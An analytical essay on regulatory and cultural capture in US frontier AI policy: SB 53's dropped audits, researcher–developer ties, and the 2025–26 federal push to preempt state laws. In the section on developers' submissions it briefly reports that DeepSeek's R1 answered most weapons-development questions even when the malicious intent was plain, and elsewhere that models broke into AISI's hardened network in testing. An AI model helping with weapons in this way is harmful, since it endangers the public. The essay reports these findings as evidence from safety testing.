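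Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. No state had enacted a frontier AI law at the time, so there was little to capture. No interviewee suggested that companies were then seeking capture through the structure of government, for example through a poor federal law that overrides better state ones. Interviewees might answer differently now that OpenAI has asked Congress to preempt state laws. However, OpenAI's plan would also require annual audits, which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not.

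### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype about technology. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection about capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, and the summits in Seoul and Paris. A Google News search for those periods returned 24,629 results. The team kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier analysis had rated the most reliable outlet, and only those with words such as "openai", "antitrust" or "summit" in the headline, which left 683. They judged 181 of these relevant from their titles and sampled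 75.

Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed in part on 44 and had no mechanism in common on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is a reasonable procedure, but with so little agreement at the start, another team using the same list could probably reach a quite different total.

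The results also depend heavily on which articles are studied. Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. For the revolving door (people moving between government and industry), the figures are 24 and 5 percent. Neither set of articles can show how common lobbying is, because reporters write about what is new or surprising and most lobbying is routine.

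Some of the 249 instances would not count as influence on policy under Wei and colleagues' definition. The most frequent included companies disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws on privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour. Ignoring copyright law, for example, may well harm people, but it does not change what a policymaker does.

Even perfect coding would record only attempts and patterns. An article about trade groups' campaign against Illinois's SB 315 would add to the count, even though the bill passed the state House by 110 to 0. To measure effects, researchers would have to compare what happened to bills that industry fought with what happened to similar bills that it left alone. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes, but they still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which the counts alone can't justify.

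Tran and colleagues examined only public comments and found less cause for alarm. They analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The results give little support to the idea that companies use comments alone to overwhelm officials with technical information. But the study did not measure how officials used the evidence they received, and a company with a good case to make in private may not bother to cite evidence for it in public. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final federal rules.

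### Two opposed accusations

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he thought was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay from the day before, in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*).

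Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei had published a long rebuttal of "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so neither man was neutral. Wei and colleagues had already warned that accusations of capture from corporate actors can serve the accusers' interests.

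Sacks's accusation is Stigler's model applied to AI. SB 53 is poor evidence for it because the law's revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up from its main duties, and the trade groups that fought the bill complained about that exemption. The accusation would fit developer licensing better, but it was OpenAI and Microsoft that wanted licensing in 2023, and Clark publicly opposed it.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes a version of the capture claim that does not require anyone to be lying about the danger. It uses the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally. In this version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. The theory also requires a bootlegger, a supporter who gains commercially from the regulation. Anthropic was the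 only frontier developer that registered support for SB 53, but the bill gave it little protection from small rivals.

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues more generally that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and explores the injustices that could follow. It defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, which fits a company that wants a rule better than one that wants to be rid of it. Because the paper warns of a risk, its case for caution does not depend on capture having already happened.

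In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies can use safety work to prevent binding rules. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the designers of file-sharing networks used code to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge think technical work, such as model evaluations, can also prevent new laws from being passed.

Yew and Judge argue that companies present evaluations as rigorous, so officials feel able to rely on voluntary safety frameworks. Companies also describe the science of evaluation as young, so it seems too early to put specific tests into law. In their account, more research makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, and legislation can wait again. They quote Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he gave the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".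 They do not claim that evaluations are useless. Both list an affiliation with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does safety research, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

Yew and Judge describe how evaluations can function, but they do not show that evaluations led any official to hold back a rule. Three states legislated anyway, so if voluntary frameworks were meant to prevent legislation, they failed, although they strongly influenced its content. Amodei's letter also fits the accusation of capture poorly, because by then he thought that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The wider industry fits it better. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry had persuaded the US government to let industry-centred expertise lead regulation, and that large parts of the industry then fought even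 SB 1047's narrow requirements.

Both accusations start from the fact that developers influenced safety rules. Sacks thinks the public loses when states regulate AI, whereas Yew and Judge worry about the lack of binding rules. More evidence of lobbying would not settle that disagreement.

### The audits missing from SB 53

The table applies Carpenter's three requirements to the removal of mandatory audits from SB 53 in summer 2025. This is a good test case because the change is specific and its timing is known.

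| What a critic must show | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The public interest called for audits | Newsom's experts favoured outside evaluation, and outsiders can rarely check whether a company follows its framework | Evidence that these audits would have made people safer at a reasonable cost |
| Policy moved towards what industry wanted | Audits were among the July amendments and gone by September | Little |
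| Industry caused the change | A legislative committee linked it to "opposition concerns", and opponents included five industry groups | Who asked for this deletion, and why legislators agreed |

The public-interest step has the least evidence. The audits would have started in 2030, so there is no harm to observe yet, and they would have checked whether a company followed its own protocols, not whether those protocols were good. But an auditor could have helped to settle the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Illinois made audits compulsory in 2026, which suggests that its legislators think they are worthwhile, but that is a political judgement rather than a measurement of what audits achieve.

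Better evidence should come from Illinois starting in 2028. If auditors there find serious breaches that were not apparent from companies' published documents, the case that Californians lost something will be much stronger. Letters or drafts from 2025 may well reveal who pushed for the deletion, but they would not show whether Californians lost anything by it.

A critic also has to consider what Newsom would have done if SB 53 had kept its audits. He had already vetoed one bill that included them. If he would have vetoed SB 53 with audits too, legislators gave them up to get a disclosure law, and the public was better off. If he would have signed it anyway, they gave up the audits for nothing. On present evidence, the deletion is a plausible case of weak capture but a poor candidate for strong capture, since even without audits SB 53 gives the public information that companies could otherwise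 withhold.

### When capture and co-production are both true

In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg use the history of cybersecurity standards for the American electric grid to argue that expertise forms inside political processes and carries values with it. They contend that most studies of capture assume that experts create expertise outside politics, so that it can be neutral.

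If they are right, the public-interest step is harder than it looks. In frontier AI, the companies and researchers who influenced the rules also defined the danger and supplied most of the tests for it. Anyone who judges SB 53 by how well it prevents catastrophes is already using their standard. Someone who uses the broader idea of safety in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes discrimination, might care little about the absence of audits and regard the law's narrow scope as the real loss.

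Co-production concerns how people came to understand a problem, while capture concerns who gained from the result and whether the public lost, so a rule can involve both, either or neither. If the missing audits are a case of capture, they probably do not involve co-production, because legislators and companies both knew what an audit was and disagreed about whether to require one, and nobody had to change their view of the danger.

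The legal definition of catastrophic risk is a better candidate for both co-production and capture. Company staff and outside researchers drew up the early list of dangers together, and legislators later adapted it. The definition would involve co-production if developers now changed their tests to fit it, and capture if companies had used their influence to exclude other serious harms, leaving the public worse off.

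To distinguish co-production from capture, a researcher could look for co-production with the test set out earlier. Evidence of capture would have to show that officials seriously considered an alternative, that industry acted against it, and that the public was harmed as a result, judged by a standard that the industry did not write. Accident records or insurance claims might eventually provide such a standard. Comparing Illinois with New York could help show how useful audits are, because the two states' laws are otherwise similar. The comparison could not show whether the states chose the right dangers to regulate, because both took their definition of catastrophic risk from California.

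## Cultural capture as an explanation of researchers' ties to developers

A researcher whom no company pays might still see AI much as a developer does. Cultural capture may explain this where lobbying cannot. James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, described cultural capture in his work on American bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. In his theory, officials come to share an industry's view through group identity, status and relationships, without bribes or threats.

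### Kwak's account of the banks

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) starts with a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, the only state whose law applied was South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak points out that an honest regulator could have believed that freeing banks from fifty states' fee rules would make credit cheaper, even though the decision looks like capture. He asks why regulators so often found the banks' arguments more convincing.

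He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, as having higher status, or as belonging to their social networks. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on people who were not regulators. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, even though the army had assigned platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz. Supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on that of the colleagues who could watch them from directly behind, unless the two seldom shared shifts.

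Kwak reported that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He also described a visit to a large bank by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Such regulators typically keep staff on site at large institutions, and Kwak thought this explained why the employee identified with the bank.

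Kwak (2013) said in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, that the hard part of making his case had been distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. His chapter concedes that "in most cases" it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. He also thought that elections and academic finance had contributed to deregulation. He defends the idea on practical grounds, arguing that a government that ignores cultural capture will guard only against bribery. This is a good reason to take precautions against cultural capture, though it gives little basis for accusing any particular person of it.

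Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble and socialise with industry staff, where the industry has high status and an attractive purpose, and where the issues are technical. Frontier AI fits this description well. In a later interview with ProMarket, an economics site, Kwak agreed that cultural capture was likely in technology, but added that technology firms often face powerful opponents, which bankers did not face during the housing boom.

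### From regulators to researchers

Kwak wrote about officials, but most safety researchers hold no public office. A critic who applies his theory to them therefore needs evidence that developers shape what researchers believe, and separate evidence that researchers shape what officials do.

To show that developers shape researchers' beliefs, the critic would need evidence that researchers' judgements moved closer to a company's after they dealt with it, and moved further than those of similar researchers who had no such dealings. To show that researchers shape policy, the critic would need a decision that officials made on researchers' advice and would probably not have made otherwise. The decision must also suit the developers. The EU code requires outside evaluation, as Yoshua Bengio wanted, but Microsoft had argued against that requirement.

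Researchers clearly influence officials, as the compute threshold's path from a white paper into law suggests. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, warned that academics and civil society groups can capture regulation too. They feared that politicians would mistake the views of the researchers most visible on social media for the field's consensus, while a "silent majority" of language-technology researchers went unheard. They admitted that nobody yet knew how much a scientist's popularity affects regulation.

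A few safety researchers are officials, so Kwak's theory applies to them directly. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group in which METR began, and was head of safety at CAISI when Transformer described the field's social ties. His career shows how closely these organisations are connected, but it is not evidence that his work is biased.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly described company executives influencing politicians directly. Seven mentioned the influence of status. One said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and promote "builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. A third thought that one executive's many personal relationships gave them more of a voice in policy debates. Nobody suggested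 that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak believed bank regulators had with banks, but there were hardly any AI regulators at the time.

These remarks are decent evidence that status matters in AI policy. But the executives who promoted "builders" were playing down the danger, so if politicians deferred to them, safety researchers lost influence.

### What the three mechanisms predict

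If group identity distorts researchers' judgement, they should trust a safety claim more when it comes from a company whose staff they regard as fellow safety researchers. The same report might persuade them more under Anthropic's name than under Meta's. Kwak considered experiments on real regulatory decisions impractical. Sending reviewers identical reports with different company names on them would be a cheap way to test this prediction, but nobody appears to have done it.

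Identity can also make researchers harsher on developers. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment. Many safety researchers likewise see their job as finding danger. Transformer quotes a paper warning that a tight-knit group might over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI systems. Such groupthink would make developers' products look worse. A cynic could reply that a frightening product also sounds powerful, and Transformer accuses companies of using talk of catastrophe to justify building quickly.

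If status influences researchers, they should put more work into subjects that prestigious companies favour than the results justify. The best candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He may be right, but grants attract researchers whether or not they admire the companies, so the effects of status and money are hard to separate. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work on the subject. If outside researchers now lose interest too, without a new result to explain it, that would be better evidence that they follow the companies.

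Cultural capture predicts that researchers will be gentler, slower or more private in criticising companies where they have friends. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or at a frontier developer. Its sources generally thought that people handled the resulting tensions in good faith. The Midas Project, which works from outside the companies, has been blunter about OpenAI than METR has. That fits the prediction, but the Midas Project is a watchdog and METR is a research group, so they would probably write differently even without personal ties to OpenAI.

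Some pressure on researchers comes from internal review rather than culture. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. An employee may drop a project for that reason without coming to agree with the company.

### Other reasons for agreement

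Researchers and developers may agree because they came from the same community. Around 2000, about fifteen years before OpenAI existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. People who already feared these dangers later joined or founded the companies. Researchers and developers would then share a view of the danger even if neither group had influenced the other since.

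Researchers may also have influenced companies. METR came up with the idea of a frontier safety policy, and Anthropic then published one. If a company and a researcher agree after the company accepts the researcher's idea, their agreement is little evidence that the company captured the researcher.

Researchers and developers may also agree because both are following the evidence. Their agreement that AI models can be dangerous hackers needs no special explanation now that two models have broken into AISI's hardened network. There is much less evidence on whether a careful company reduces the danger by building frontier models itself. Kwak expected people to rely on identity, status and relationships when they cannot easily judge an argument on its merits, so this question is a better place to look for cultural capture.

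A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their view. Officials would then hear more from researchers whom the companies like, so the effect on policy could be much the same as that of capture even though no researcher had changed their mind.

| Explanation | Researchers' views before a job or grant | Their views afterwards | Similar researchers without ties |
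|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural capture | Differ from the developer's | Move towards the developer's without new evidence | Do not make the same move |
| Common origins | Already close to the developer's | Change little | Hold similar views if they belong to the same community |
| Researchers influenced companies | Researchers hold the view first | The company moves towards them | Often hold the same view |
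| Evidence | Vary | Follow the evidence, even against the developer | Reach the same conclusions from the same evidence |
| Selection | Already close to the developer's | Change little | Those who disagree get fewer jobs and grants |

The most useful observations would be researchers' positions before and after they take a job or a grant. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Before starting, he set out his views on safety-focused people working at companies like Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thought the existential risks from AI were substantial and supported restraint in developing more capable systems. If he later dropped that support without giving a new argument, it would count somewhat in favour of cultural capture.

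Money would complicate even this case. Carlsmith accepted that owning Anthropic shares carried "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader asked why he was comfortable taking them, given that his own evaluation of Claude might suggest that further training was unsafe. He is also an unusually careful example, since few people publish their views for later comparison. (Communications staff at both employers saw the post before he published it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.)

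A proper study would follow many researchers and compare those who got a job with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose that 40 percent of each group supported mandatory audits at the start. Two years later, support has fallen to 25 percent among those hired and 35 percent among those rejected. The job would then account for a fall of about 10 percentage points, because (40 − 25) − (40 − 35) = 10. (These numbers are invented.)

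Even that result could mean that employees had learned something true about how audits work in practice. Studying employees after they leave would help, because what they learned should stay with them, while social pressure should fade. But people who leave are often those who already disagreed.

Until somebody does such a study, common origins seem the best explanation for why researchers and developers both fear catastrophe. Cultural capture is more plausible as an explanation of which topics researchers choose and which rules they consider realistic, but even for that the evidence is mostly remarks by people in the field.

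### Remedies and their costs

Many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that measures aimed specifically at cultural capture would be "largely intractable". It is easier to reduce researchers' dependence on developers than to change whom they like or admire.

Independent funding would let researchers displease a developer without risking their salaries, but it is hard to find enough of it. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Relying on one donor this much creates another kind of dependence. Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, groups that refuse such money, as METR does, could fall behind those that accept it. Governments could fund the research instead,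 but researchers would then have to worry about offending ministers.

Disclosing interests takes little effort and lets readers decide how far to discount a finding. It works better for shares and grants than for friendships. Few researchers would want to list their friends and former partners in every paper, and in such a small field the lists might be too long to be useful. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

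A legal right of access would probably do more, because a developer could no longer refuse an evaluator's next request after an unwelcome finding. Kwak told ProMarket that data can matter more than money in industry's influence on academics, and unreleased models are probably at least as important to AI evaluators. But a legal right would also give more people access to dangerous or commercially valuable secrets, and companies might hand over only what the law required. Kwak cites research suggesting that an agency can learn more from firms when its preferences are closer to theirs, so compulsory access could leave evaluators with more documents but fewer candid conversations.

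Reviewers from outside the field would have different friends and admire different people. Kwak suggested that agencies appoint devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view, and AI evaluators could do the same. The main drawback is the time this takes. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. OpenAI launched two Astra models in less time.

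Outsiders also need someone to listen to them. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy. Developers would find it harder to ignore outside reviewers of AI models if they had to answer the reviewers' objections in writing, as OpenAI did with METR's recommendations on gpt-oss.

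## The 2025 US policy reversal and the split among the partners

Researchers and developers could agree that advanced AI was dangerous but still disagree about what a government should do. This disagreement hardly mattered in Washington for eighteen months, because the Biden administration mostly asked both groups for things they were already willing to give. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with other priorities, the partners' positions diverged.

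### How far there was a coalition

By the end of 2023, developers, safety researchers and the Biden administration all supported testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and having a government institute that could examine models, but they agreed much less about law. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level. In spoken testimony he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Microsoft's president also endorsed licensing that year, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it.

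SB 1047 divided them further in 2024, when OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it was probably worth passing. Eight members of Congress, all Democrats, wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto it. *The tech industry is the biggest blocker to meaningful AI*, an August 2024 essay, took their letter as a sign that Democrats would probably have blocked binding national rules too. Republican leaders had already rejected such rules.

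A coalition supported testing and disclosure at a time when neither had yet forced a company to give up a product. The coalition was already failing over SB 1047, the first prominent bill with heavy penalties, about five months before Trump took office.

### Revocation and the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The revocation ended the requirement that developers report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". It also gave them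 180 days to write an action plan.

The US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the policy reversal. A president had created the reporting duty by executive order, so his successor could revoke it the same way, but the testing agreements also suited the companies.

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The summit was also the deadline for companies to publish the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join a statement on AI that more than 60 nations signed in Paris.

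Vance argued that restricting AI just as it was taking off would stifle it and protect the firms already on top. He suspected that the loudest calls for safety rules came from "people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* welcomed this passage as a blow against collusion by top AI companies. Near the end of the speech, Vance said that safety concerns would not all be abandoned, but that the priority now was opportunity, according to the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025).

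His suspicion of incumbents was a reasonable response to the licensing proposals of 2023, but it quickly became outdated. A month after the speech, two of the largest developers asked the administration to protect them from state regulation.

### What developers asked for

The White House received more than 8,700 submissions on its planned AI Action Plan, according to TechTarget. In its submission, Google asked for federal policy to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on developing frontier AI.

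OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a "reimagined" version of the AI Safety Institute. The government would test models on secure premises, help set standards for evaluating them and share classified intelligence about threats. In exchange for taking part, companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

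In 2023 Altman wanted companies to need a public agency's permission to build a powerful model. The 2025 proposal would make dealing with the agency voluntary and reward companies that chose to do so. OpenAI still named hacking and biological weapons as risks, so its view of who should decide had changed more than its view of the danger.

OpenAI justified the deal by citing 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. Its only example of the kind of state rule it wanted to override was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. The company also argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American firms than Chinese ones. This is true of nearly any American law, but the argument has some merit where the firms compete directly.

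Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's agreements with developers. It argued that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. Anthropic also reported that its own latest model had become better able to help with aspects of biological weapons development, and that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of the weapons questions Anthropic put to it, even when the malicious intent was plain.

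The two companies also disagreed about chips. Biden's last export rule sorted countries into tiers, and OpenAI wanted more countries in the freest tier, with no caps on how much computing power they could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter limits. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic recommended lowering that number to prevent smuggling. Both companies based their different recommendations on competition with China.

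| | 2023 and 2024 | Submission of March 2025 | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman proposed a licensing agency; its leaders opposed SB 1047 | Voluntary testing in return for preemption | Proposed compulsory frameworks and audits in 2026, still with preemption |
| Anthropic | Clark opposed licensing; Amodei came to favour SB 1047 on balance | Keep the institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Supported SB 53; gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards |
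| Google | Signed the White House commitments | Preemption of state frontier rules | Agreed in 2026 to let CAISI test models before release |

Safety groups also adapted to the new audience. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research non-profit, organised its advice around trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) began by strongly agreeing with the White House about American leadership, then warned that today's AI was "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". Both groups may have believed everything they wrote, but they made the case for safety largely in terms of national strength.

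Altman testified before Congress that May for the first time since 2023. Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (2025) reports that he now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman found that references to AI safety, which Altman had mentioned dozens of times in 2023, were notably absent. Some of that difference comes from the setting, since senators had called the 2025 hearing to discuss beating China and the 2023 hearing to discuss oversight. OpenAI's submission two months earlier is better evidence that the company's position had changed, because OpenAI chose its contents.

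### The attempts to stop state laws

Congress came close to giving the developers more than they had asked for. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Amodei had opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt. The Senate vote is a poor guide to how many senators objected from the start, since support had collapsed by then and few would have wanted to be on the losing side.

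The administration published its Action Plan on July 23. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarised its main themes as deregulation, permitting, government procurement and export controls. In the plan, the administration asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, a much weaker measure than a moratorium. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

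On December 11 Trump acted without Congress, signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law. OpenAI had acknowledged as much in a footnote to its submission, which noted that preemption would take an act of Congress. The order relied on indirect pressure instead:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
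- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful outputs.

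The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, but two of the order's provisions fit SB 53 better. One directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. The other concerns the proposed federal disclosure standard, which fits SB 53 because most of what that law requires is disclosure.

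The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on March 20, with recommendations for Congress. It was more direct about frontier laws, stating that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalise developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. States could keep their zoning powers, rules for their own use of AI, and general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

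Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the four-page framework thin on details. The Daily Herald reported that a spokesperson for Newsom accused Trump of trying to "gut" laws that keep Californians safe. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) expected that anything similar would be extremely hard to pass, even in a Republican-controlled Congress, because the disagreements did not follow party lines.

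### The administration's reasons

Trump gave three reasons in the December order for overriding state laws. He argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders. All three reasons reflect the belief that the United States is racing adversaries for supremacy in AI and could lose through overregulation.

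The complaint about start-ups is fair for AI legislation in general, since a small company that sells hiring software in thirty states could well face thirty different definitions of discrimination. The complaint is much weaker against the frontier laws, which are close copies of one another and exempt nearly every start-up from their main duties. The complaint about bias hardly applies to these laws, because they deal with weapons, hacking and loss of control.

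The third reason is stronger. A model trained in California is used in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one. The White House's framework describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. Many people who want strict rules would also prefer one good federal law to several state laws.

But the framework does not offer such a law. It recommends that Congress rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. Its main passage on frontier models calls for security agencies to develop the technical capacity to understand them and to plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. It would not require developers to test models for catastrophic risk or publish a safety framework. If Congress had followed it in March 2026, Californians would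 have lost SB 53 without getting a federal equivalent.

### Money, soldiers and statehouses

With Congress undecided, the partners began to spend on elections. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political committees, announced more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over state rules. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

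In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards and candidates from both parties who favour them. The gift was at most a fifth of what Leading the Future had announced, but it is still a large sum for one company to spend in support of being regulated. Anyone who shares the administration's suspicion of incumbents will see it as an attempt to buy favourable rules. The industry did not have a single position, since people at the two leading developers were paying for opposite outcomes.

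A dispute with the Pentagon further divided Anthropic from the administration. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for any lawful purpose. At the end of February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

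The Pentagon had a sensible point that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide what armed forces may lawfully do. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Theories of capture explain little of this dispute, because the company was trying to limit what the state could do with its product and the state was punishing it for that. Cooperation on testing survived the breach, and by May CAISI had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic. In September the company signed Trump's safety accord.

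Safety researchers had much less money and focused mainly on the states, where several of their organisations backed SB 53. Campaigners such as PauseAI appealed to the public through protests. They did not all agree with one another. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, Salib (2025) complained that writers who thought AI could kill thousands or millions of people, and who agreed that targeted rules were necessary, kept opposing the targeted bills legislators actually wrote.

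### What survived

The Action Plan kept government evaluation of models. It directed CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and it called for investment in the science of testing and in methods for understanding and controlling models. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the stronger safety testing and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission. Anthropic also wanted transparency standards, which it considered a crucial next step.

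Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate its influence, and the thousands of submissions included many other possible sources. OpenAI had also suggested keeping a version of the institute, so the two developers both defended the testing centre even though they disagreed about state law.

The state laws also survived, although threats of lawsuits and lost grants may have discouraged other states. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order against state regulation. She signed its amendments one week after the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and Illinois added compulsory audits that July.

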